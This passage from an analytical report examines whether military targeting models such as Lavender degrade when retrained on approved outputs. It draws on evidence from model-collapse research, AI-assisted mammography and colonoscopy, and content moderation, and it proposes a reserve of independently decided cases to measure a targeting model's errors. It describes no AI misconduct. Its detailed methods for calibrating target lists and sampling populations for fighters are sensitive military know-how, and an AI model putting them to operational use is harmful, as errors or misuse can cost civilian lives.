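Here φ is the chance that the reviewer keeps a correct label and ψ is the chance that he keeps a wrong one, so φ/ψ is the likelihood ratio of an approval. Without any review, the breakdown point is 50%. It rises to 51% with the hypothetical reviewer who only confirms that a target is male, and to 76% with the careful one.

The formula can't be taken literally for targeting, where it would imply that a model with Lavender's reported error rate of 10% could safely learn from its own labels with no review. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also treats the machine's mistakes as random noise. If a model mislabels 10% of people at random, right labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of person, but if that 10% consists of all the paramedics, every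 label it gives a paramedic is wrong.

Feng and colleagues' experiments are more informative about what checking can do. They trained a model on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, and about 20% of its answers were within 1% of the correct value. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. When the checker kept all the right answers but let through about half of the wrong ones, the new model still matched the old one.

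In Yi and colleagues' theory, a checker with mistaken beliefs can help at first, but over many rounds the model converges on those beliefs. A stricter checker changes only how fast the model converges. In one experiment, a model trained on only 500 handwritten digits generated new ones for 40 rounds, and a checker filtered them. Its digits ended up looking about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 images, whereas without the filter they degenerated.

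The checker in these experiments helps by bringing in outside information. An analyst who consults a source the model never used can do the same, but B.'s 20-second check would not count as this kind of verification. An analyst with a loose definition of "operative" would, over many rounds, teach the model that definition, however carefully he applied it.

### What carries over to a targeting model

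The paramedics in the worked example disappeared because each model generated the population used to train the next one. That can't happen with a scoring model, because its phone and movement records come from real people. A paramedic who drives at night will keep doing so however often engineers retrain the model. A score affects the next model only if someone stores it, or an approval based on it, as a label.

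A scoring model can still become wrong about a person who remains in its data. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with pictures of activities, the images came from the same real collection throughout, so they still included the minority gender for each activity. But the labels recorded that minority less often, becoming more male for activities with mostly men and more female for activities with mostly women.

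Suppose 100 people in a town often travel at night and change phones. Ninety are fighters and ten are paramedics. Analysts label all 100 correctly, but the first model cannot tell the two groups apart, so it recommends everyone with this pattern. In each of the next nine rounds, it recommends another 100 such people in the same proportions, and hurried reviewers approve them all, which labels them as fighters. If engineers keep only the newest labels, no paramedic in the data is labeled correctly. If they keep all the labels, ten of the 100 paramedics are. Even if engineers then add a feature that separates the groups, such as calls to an ambulance dispatcher, the new model will be trained on data that labels most paramedics as fighters.

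Gerstgrasser and colleagues' reassuring result only partly applies to targeting systems. Keeping the seed labels preserves the exceptions, but it doesn't stop repeated errors of the same kind from outweighing them in training. Dohmatob and colleagues' result fits better because it concerns real inputs and a consistently wrong rule. Their exact formula doesn't apply, since a targeting model is probably not linear and people review only the cases it selects.

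This could be deadly for civilians with unusual patterns of life, even if the model's overall precision stays the same. In the example, 90% of the recommendations are right in every round, and the rest are all paramedics. Journalists, aid drivers and families who share a phone could be in the same position. Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare events are often relevant to marginalised groups. Unusual fighters could disappear from the labels too, but the model would then miss them as targets. If Lavender learned only from known operatives, as Colonel Yoav's slides suggest, it may have had no labelled civilians from the start, unlike the model in this example, whose seed labels include the exceptions.

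Nobody outside the Israeli or US military knows whether engineers keep the seed labels. The research supports keeping them, but generally on the assumption that the original data remain true. A new rule of engagement can make old labels wrong, which gives engineers a good reason to discard them unless the force also stored the facts behind them.

### Language models that write intelligence

The original experiments more closely resemble another military use of AI, in which language models write translations, summaries or assessments. If these texts go into an intelligence database and engineers later train a new model on it, that model learns from the output of earlier ones.

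In March 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had been building a large language model from intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages. The model was meant to answer questions about people under surveillance. Former security officials confirmed the project, and Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, had described it in a public talk in 2024. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had used it.

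Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called such a model a guessing machine whose guesses could end up incriminating people. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official, said it might detect threats that humans miss but could also draw false connections. The Israeli military declined to discuss specific tools but said it uses technology through a meticulous process in which professional staff play an integral part. Campbell and Rosen were warning about errors, which a model can make without being trained on its own output. No public source shows that Unit 8200's model was trained that way.

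The reported training data also offer some protection against collapse, because the calls and messages record what people said and the unit can intercept new ones every day. The risk would come from training later versions on the model's own translations and reports.

The Hamas code word *batikh* (watermelon) illustrates how this could happen. Suppose that in 100 reports written by analysts, the word means a bomb 95 times and a fruit five times, because analysts seldom write up calls about fruit. A model that can't tell the calls apart and always picks the more likely meaning will write "bomb" every time. If the next version learns only from those translations, it will have no example of the ordinary meaning, and a greengrocer's calls will then enter the database as talk of bombs.

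The closest experiment, by Feng and colleagues, used news summaries. They trained the language model Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise the whole collection. A new model trained on the same number of Llama-2's summaries, unchecked, did worse than the first. With more of these summaries, it nearly caught up. When the researchers used Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, to choose which ones to train on, the result was about the same as choosing at random. An army therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be good at checking an older one's reports.

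The type of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic text did not necessarily harm large models, which contradicts some of the broader claims about collapse. Most of the benefits came from rephrased versions of real text, while textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often did harm. By analogy, translations of intercepted calls may be safer training material than assessments that a model writes from scratch. But the paper measured how well models predict text, and a fluent mistranslation can still make a fruit seller look like a suspect.

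Labelling machine-written text at the source would help engineers keep it out of the training data. Taori and Hashimoto report that researchers at Google began to watermark machine translations because they feared their translation model would learn from its own output. Labelling is easier for an army, which controls its database and can mark each text when the software saves it. But Unit 8200 may also receive texts from other organisations' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines that kind of exchange and notes that generated text tends to leave out rare content. To keep such text out of its training data, a force would need its partners to mark their texts too.

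Without such marks, engineers might keep the reports the model is most confident about. *ForTIFAI* (2025) found that a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B was much more confident about text it had generated itself than about text it had not seen before. Selecting by confidence could therefore favour the model's own writing over an analyst's, regardless of accuracy.

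## What happened in medical imaging and content moderation as machines took over human judgments?

Outsiders can't measure how automation has changed intelligence analysts' judgments, because armed forces don't publish error rates or say how often they retrain their models. Hospitals and social media companies have handed similar judgments to software, and far more is public about the results. The medical evidence is stronger, because a biopsy can often show whether a doctor or a model was right.

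### One reader instead of two

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and some cases then go to a conference. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that this helps catch cancers without recalling too many healthy women. But radiologists are scarce, and most of the hundreds of images they read each week show no sign of cancer. Software could save much of this work, but the programmes would lose one of the two independent judgments.

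In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. If every examination in the control group was read exactly twice, this reduction means that about 12% of examinations in the AI group had a second reader. In an interim analysis, the rate of false alarms was 1.5% in both groups.

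The single readers could still have missed cancers that two readers would have found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers aimed only to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did.

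Interval cancers also make it possible to calculate sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% in the AI group (6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55)) and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The reported check of Lavender could not have measured sensitivity because it covered only people the software had selected. A missed tumour usually keeps growing until a doctor finds it, so the people running a screening programme eventually learn about many of its misses.

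The formula counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that would never have harmed the woman. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. MASAI is strong evidence that AI can replace the second reader for most mammograms without more cancers being diagnosed between screening rounds, but it doesn't show how many lives the change saves.

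MASAI also didn't produce independent human labels, because its radiologists could see the software's marks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. The software acted as a third reader that could send a case to the conference by itself. Dembrower and colleagues, who ran the study, reported in 2023 that one radiologist plus AI would have found 261 cancers among about 55,600 women, compared with 250 for two radiologists. Their design saved no reading time during the study, but it let them compare every combination of readers on the same women.

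### What later cancers can and can't teach a model

The final MASAI results came out about three years after the last women joined the trial. Even then, an interval cancer doesn't prove that a radiologist made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). They saw nothing suspicious in the other 82, and some of those cancers may not yet have existed when the mammograms were taken. Similarly, a man found in an armed group may have joined after an analyst correctly cleared him.

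A model can get better at detecting the cancers radiologists already find without getting better at detecting others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version. A test using only the cancers radiologists found would have shown a clear improvement, but not the lack of progress on interval cancers. The cause isn't clear, and many interval cancers may not have been visible on the mammograms. A targeting model tested only on people analysts had already identified could likewise get better at identifying them without getting better at identifying others.

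Screening programmes can find out what happened to women they did not recall. Pagan and colleagues point out that a model's decisions don't distort its training data if every case enters the data regardless of the decision. A cancer registry comes close to meeting this condition, because it records a diagnosis whether or not screening flagged the woman. Developers of targeting models have no comparable registry of everyone who belongs to an armed group.

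### When the software is wrong

Trials such as MASAI measure average performance, so they can't show how the software's mistakes affect a doctor's judgment. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested this by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion with help from what they thought was a new AI product. The researchers had made up its suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

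| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a hospital had stored the inexperienced readers' ratings as labels, about four in five labels would have been wrong in the cases where the software was wrong. But the experiment probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary practice. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than Sánchez considers normal for software in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Part of the gap also exists because correct suggestions helped the readers, not because wrong ones misled them.

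Experience protected doctors better in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. When the software wrongly marked a healthy vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 readings under each condition, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it suggests that the effect depends on the task.

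Software can also mislead readers when it fails to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Working alone, they detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the software missed, but with its prompts they detected only 39%. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. If the result holds more widely, labels from assisted readers will contain many of the model's misses as well as its false alarms. This problem is likely to be worse in targeting, because analysts may never open the file of someone the model did not flag.

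People also defer to other people. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI. So a second analyst who sees a colleague's answer first is not an independent check either. Training does not necessarily solve the problem. In another trial, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received some wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received only its normal suggestions. That trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

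### Do doctors lose the skill to work alone?

A force that wants independent labels needs analysts who can still judge a case without the software. Researchers have studied whether doctors lose this kind of skill in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. The standard measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

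AI helps doctors detect adenomas during colonoscopy, though less in routine practice than in trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, which found a detection rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. In routine practice, *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* found a rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without, and no gain for advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind.

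*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how the same doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 that switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 examinations without AI from the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

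Something other than AI may have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The real increase was larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Busier doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

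The patients differed too. Those examined after AI arrived were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI arrived. The adjustment can't correct for differences between the patients that the researchers did not measure.

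A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

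| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using AI. They also found more when they later worked without it, but this improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the period with AI than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range includes a modest loss but not the 31% reduction estimated in Poland.

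Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once AI is gone. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a loss confined to those. The Polish results are consistent with such a loss, since the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from the team behind a Japanese study, also reports that doctors maintained their detection without AI. Pedersen and colleagues caution that the Japanese study lasted three years, so the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss.

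The disagreement is partly about what counts as losing a skill. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that if AI reliably finds polyps, doctors may search less closely and spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

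They also argued that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that rely on such doctors for their unaided group will exaggerate the benefit of AI. Zhou finds this claim hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had already used AI. An armed force could make the same mistake by comparing a model with analysts who had relied on it for a year.

The Polish arrangement more closely resembles a force whose analysts use software on most cases and decide a few alone. Those solo decisions would still be independent of the model's output, but if the drop in Poland was real, they would be less accurate than the seed labels.

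### Retraining on records the model has changed

Most evidence on what happens when hospitals retrain models after using them comes from simulations. Vaid and colleagues (2023), in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, used data from about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the use of a model that predicted which patients would die. In the simulation, doctors treated some of the patients the model flagged, and some of those patients survived. The records then included survivors who had shown signs of danger, so the retrained model associated those signs with a lower risk of death. With sensitivity held at 90%, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining, depending on how often doctors acted on its predictions and how well the treatment worked.

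In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam and colleagues (2020) simulated clinicians who trusted a model and let its wrong predictions influence what they recorded. Models retrained on those records raised more false alarms.

In the first simulation, a correct warning leads to a treatment that prevents the predicted death, so the prediction looks wrong in the record. Engineers would see the model's measured accuracy fall and could look for the reason. In the second, the recorded label matches the model's output even when the model is wrong, so measured accuracy doesn't reveal the errors. Hurried approvals in targeting would hide errors in the same way.

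Hospitals have also used poor models without noticing. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time and could not judge the model's overall record.

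Sánchez also cites a case in which the label was the problem. A widely used type of algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their treatment costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm overlooked many of them. In a simulation that used illness as the label instead, the proportion of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original algorithm predicted costs accurately, so checking those predictions would not have exposed the problem. Counting ministry employees as "Hamas operatives" would create the same kind of error.

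### Content moderation, where the rule is the only truth

Social media companies have no test that can check a moderator's decision the way a biopsy can check a radiologist's diagnosis. Whether a post counts as hate speech depends on a rule the company wrote, and the only way to check one person's reading of that rule is to ask another person.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains on its transparency site that its software learns from human reviewers' decisions and sends them the posts it can't classify confidently. As the software improves, reviewers see fewer clear-cut cases and more borderline ones. Their decisions on borderline posts are useful for training the software to classify similar posts, but they can't show how it performs overall. Meta therefore also has reviewers label a random sample of what users see, including posts that nobody reported and no software flagged,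 to estimate how much forbidden material it misses.

When the pandemic kept many reviewers away in spring 2020, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review. The company took down about 11 million videos in the second quarter, roughly twice as many as usual, and the share of successful appeals rose from about a quarter to about half. YouTube had chosen to risk removing too much rather than too little, so the extra mistakes came from a lower threshold for removal as well as from the missing reviewers.

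More recent cuts are meant to be permanent. In October 2024, TikTok laid off several hundred people in Malaysia, many of them moderators. In 2025 it announced plans to cut about 150 jobs in Berlin and put hundreds more at risk in Britain. It said at the time that automation found and removed about 85% of the posts it took down for breaking its rules. In Barcelona, a contractor that moderated posts for Meta cut about 2,000 jobs. Layoffs in one city don't prove that a company employs fewer moderators overall, since companies move this work between countries. TikTok's 85% figure doesn't measure how many removals were correct or how many rule-breaking posts stayed up.

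In January 2025, Meta loosened its policy on hateful conduct, limited much of its automated enforcement to serious violations, and began requiring more confidence before its software removed a post. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that one or two in every ten removals the previous month might have been mistakes. A few months later, Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. This doesn't show that its software had become better at distinguishing violations from permitted posts, because Meta had also removed fewer posts under narrower rules. The new rules allowed some posts that reviewers had correctly labelled as violations, which made those labels wrong. A targeting label can become wrong in the same way when the rules of engagement change.

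### What European law makes platforms reveal

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how they use automation in moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, but does not prescribe one way to calculate that rate. Suppose software removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and reviewers restore 25,000 posts. The company could report that it reversed 2.5% of its automated removals, while a critic could say that half of the removals reviewed were wrong. The true error rate could lie between these figures or outside them, because people who appeal are not a random sample and reviewers also make mistakes. Measuring it reliably would require a random sample of all the removals, checked by people who did not know what the software had decided.

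The largest platforms must also submit a statement to a public database for each moderation decision and mark it as fully, partly or not automated. This provides a basic record of provenance, but Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million entries from the database's first 100 days and found a considerable share inconsistent, with X showing the most problems. The "partly automated" label also doesn't distinguish a moderator who studied a flagged post from one who clicked "accept" without reading it.

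The Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a decision, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions aren't binding. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so appeals can reveal missed violations as well as wrongful removals.

### When the human label comes from a language model

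Companies and researchers often pay people online to write or label training examples. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked such workers to summarise medical abstracts and looked for signs of machine-written text, including whether the workers had pasted their answers. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later study, the estimate was about 30%. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

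The machine-assisted summaries were good but more alike than those people wrote themselves, and the workers who were asked to avoid language models left out more of the essential information. A buyer who wants the best summary might accept the help, but one who wants to know what people think should not. Summarising takes much more effort than clicking "yes" or "no", so workers may be less tempted to use a model for simple labelling tasks. Kolt and colleagues note that AI can now outperform people at some kinds of text annotation. On those tasks, an AI-generated answer might be more accurate than a worker's own, but it would no longer be an independent check on the model.

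An intelligence unit has more control over its analysts' computers than a company has over strangers working at home. It may also supply the language model they use. If an analyst asks an approved assistant to summarise a suspect's calls before she decides, her judgment depends on a machine even if she never sees the targeting model's score.

### How far the comparison with targeting goes

| | Outside evidence | How fast it arrives | Who can contest an error | Do the rules change? |
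|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging | Biopsies and later cancers | Days for a biopsy, years for a missed cancer | Patients, other doctors and courts | Slowly |
| Content moderation | None beyond another reading of the rule | Days to months, if someone appeals | Users and, in the EU, dispute bodies | Often |
| Targeting | Captured documents and some investigations after strikes | Months or years, if at all | Mostly survivors, journalists and monitors, after the strike | Sometimes overnight |

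The benefits of medical AI depend on how easily a person can check its output. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy because it points to a specific spot that the doctor can easily inspect. Software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs works in much the same way, so MASAI gives some reason to expect that it could help analysts. MASAI gives much less support to a system that scores people for membership of an armed group, because an analyst can't see membership by looking more closely. Sánchez reports that when doctors worked through complex written cases, access to the language model GPT-4 barely changed their scores (76% with it and 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. This may be because the doctors could not tell when to believe the model, but the trial did not test that explanation.

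Hospitals can also use a low threshold for flagging cancer because they test further before treatment. When a mammogram wrongly suggests cancer, the woman waits anxiously and may have a biopsy, which then corrects the label. In targeting, a strike may follow the recommendation directly, and it can kill the person whose status was in doubt and destroy the evidence that might have cleared him.

Patients can also complain and sue. Sánchez cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A social media user whose post is removed finds out and can appeal. A man on a target list doesn't normally know he is on it, so he cannot point out, for example, that he gave his phone to his brother. In some armies a military lawyer can object before a strike, but the lawyer works from the force's own file.

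Content moderation is more like targeting than medical imaging is in two ways. Those in charge can change the rules, and the people being watched adapt to avoid detection, as when spammers misspell banned words or fighters change phones. Medical results may therefore overstate how long a targeting model stays accurate after its last good set of labels.

Medicine and moderation also have far more cases to learn from than armies do. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women to compare interval cancer rates of less than two per 1,000, and platforms can sample from millions of posts a day. An army might be looking for a few thousand fighters in a population that is moving and under fire. It can also check a random sample that includes people the software did not flag, but its estimate of how many fighters it misses will be much less precise.

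## How could a force keep enough independent decisions to check its models?

A force that tests a model against its own analysts assumes that their answers are a fair standard. The Israeli officer B. gave a reason to doubt this when he told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." If he is right, the force may mark its model down for disagreeing with people who were wrong.

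### Are human decisions good enough?

Research gives B. some support. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' judgments about people's health or behaviour with predictions from a formula or statistical table. The formulas and tables were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in at most about one study in six.

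Experts also disagree with each other, a problem Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call "noise" in their book of that name. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 intelligence estimate had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they meant, their answers ranged from one in five to four in five.

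Asylum judges, like targeting analysts, decide a stranger's status on incomplete evidence. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. Experts can also disagree with their own earlier decisions. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 fingerprint examiners pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier, and the examiners repeated only about 90% of their decisions that two prints did or did not match.

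Grove and colleagues could show that formulas did better than human judgment because the studies had an outcome to compare both against, such as a later diagnosis. Targeting rarely has one. Lavender was reportedly trained on data about people whom intelligence staff had already classified, so even if grief didn't affect its scores, they still depended on human judgment and could have reproduced any bias in those classifications.

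A standard for checking a model can also be useful if it is sometimes wrong, as long as its errors differ from the model's. Suppose a model recommends 100 people as targets, of whom 90 are members of an armed group and 10 are civilians. An analyst who works independently misjudges a fifth of each group, calling 18 members civilians and two civilians members. She disagrees with the model about 26 people, the 18 members she misjudged and the eight civilians she identified correctly. Investigating those 26 more closely could therefore reveal eight of the model's ten errors. A second analyst makes half as many mistakes, but they are the same ten as the model's because he reads the file the model's software prepared. Comparing his decisions with the model's would reveal none of its errors.

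The first analyst calls only 74 of the 100 people members, which understates the model's precision. The force can correct for this if it knows her error rate *e* and the share *m* of people she calls members:

precision = (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

If *m* is 74% and *e* is 20%, the result is 90%. The force can estimate *e* by giving the same cases to two analysts. If the analysts err independently and at the same rate, they will disagree in 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the cases, or 32% when *e* is 20%.

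That calculation detects only errors that the two analysts do not share. If both count rescue workers as operatives, they will agree, and their error rate will look lower than it is. Of the matches that the fingerprint examiners wrongly ruled out the first time, they wrongly ruled out 30% again. So B.'s objection is partly right. Two analysts who both lost friends on 7 October might share a bias that comparing their decisions would not reveal. A force could ask people from another unit or an allied service to repeat some of the cases, although they might share the force's definitions.

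### A reserve, step by step

A force could keep a reserve of cases that humans decide without the model, and test the model against those decisions. Software would draw the cases at random from everyone the model scores, with a known chance of selection for each person, because analysts might choose easy cases. The draw would include people below the threshold, since otherwise the force would learn nothing about the members the model had missed.

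Including people below the threshold also makes it possible to hide the score. If every file in the reserve came from above the threshold, an analyst who received one would know that the model had flagged that person. If half come from below it, receiving a file reveals little. The force also has to hide anything else that reveals the model's answer, such as a colleague's note that begins "flagged by the system" or a record that the person is already on a strike list.

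The analysts then work from raw evidence, such as call recordings rather than summaries, because a file that the model's software assembled may contain the same faulty data that caused the model's error. Some of the evidence will still have passed through other software, such as a program that matches phones to people. For at least part of the reserve, someone should identify the phone's user by another method, such as an informant or a voice comparison.

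Two analysts decide each case separately, because a second person who has seen the first answer may defer to it. Each records the facts, the reasons for the decision, the evidence they saw and the version of the rules that applied. The force can then check later whether an analyst made an independent decision or approved an existing answer, and can reuse the facts if its policy changes.

When the two analysts disagree, a third reads both sets of reasons, still without seeing the score, and looks for further evidence. The database should keep the original answers as well as the final one, because the rate of disagreement measures noise in the analysts' judgments. It should also accept "undecided" as an answer. If the final answers for a sample of flagged people are 80% members, 8% civilians and 12% undecided, the model's precision in that sample is between 80% and 92%. Forcing analysts to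 choose would produce a single figure based partly on guesses.

Engineers must keep the reserve's results out of training, or the next model will have learned the answers to its own test. If they keep adjusting a model until it does well on one set of cases, it will end up fitted to that set even if it never trained on it, so each test needs some fresh cases. But the people who decide on strikes must see the results, because if the reserve shows that a man on the target list is a civilian, the force has to take him off it.

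### What it would cost

The margin-of-error formula that applied to the check of Lavender also gives the number of cases a force needs for a chosen margin *d*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

The table assumes that 90% of recommendations are right and that two analysts each spend five hours on a case. Five hours is the longest review that Dwoskin's sources described, but building a case from raw evidence could take longer.

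| Margin of error, either way | Cases above the threshold | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 140 | 1,400 |
| 3 points | 380 | 3,800 |
| 2 points | 860 | 8,600 |
| 1 point | 3,460 | 34,600 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. A margin of 2 points takes 8,600 hours, which is between four and five years of one analyst's work. If all of the roughly 300 soldiers at Israel's target centre could do this work for eight hours a day, they would finish in under four days. Repeating it every three months would take about 4% of their time.

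These margins assume the final answers are correct. If a single analyst judged each case and was wrong 20% of the time, correcting for those errors would widen the margin for 860 cases from 2 points to about 5. This is another reason to pay for a second analyst and someone to resolve disagreements.

Members whom the model missed are much harder to count, because they are rare among the people it did not flag. If a million people score below the threshold and 5,000 of them (0.5%) are members, a random sample of 860 would contain about four. If the force found four, it could conclude only that the model had missed between about 1,300 and 12,000 members. To estimate the number to within 1,000 either way, the force would need to review about 19,100 cases, which would take about 191,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 analysts.

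Sampling by score band reduces this. The force divides people into bands by score, samples more heavily from bands where members are more likely to be found, and weights the results to match the population. The next table uses invented numbers to show the most efficient division for the same margin of 1,000.

| Score band | People | Members missed | Share who are members | Cases to draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
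| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 3,000 | 15% | 1,150 |
| Middle | 180,000 | 1,600 | 0.9% | 2,720 |
| Lowest | 800,000 | 400 | 0.05% | 2,880 |

The total falls to 6,750 cases, about a third of what a simple random sample would need, but they still take 67,500 hours. To divide the work this way, the force must first know roughly how many members each band contains, which it could perhaps estimate from a small first sample.

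A force that drew no cases from the lowest band would never learn about members whom the model confidently scores as civilians. If the model learned mainly from people around commanders, many junior fighters could be in that band. Sampling it takes 2,880 cases, more than 40% of the work, to find one or two members.

Analysts' false alarms matter more when members are rare. Among 19,100 people drawn at random from below the threshold, about 95 would be members. If one analyst wrongly called 2% of the civilians members, she would add 380 false members and make the model appear to miss five times as many members as it does. Two analysts whose errors were independent would both wrongly call only eight civilians members. If both worked from the same faulty data, they would share many more false alarms.

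### Cheaper checks and what they miss

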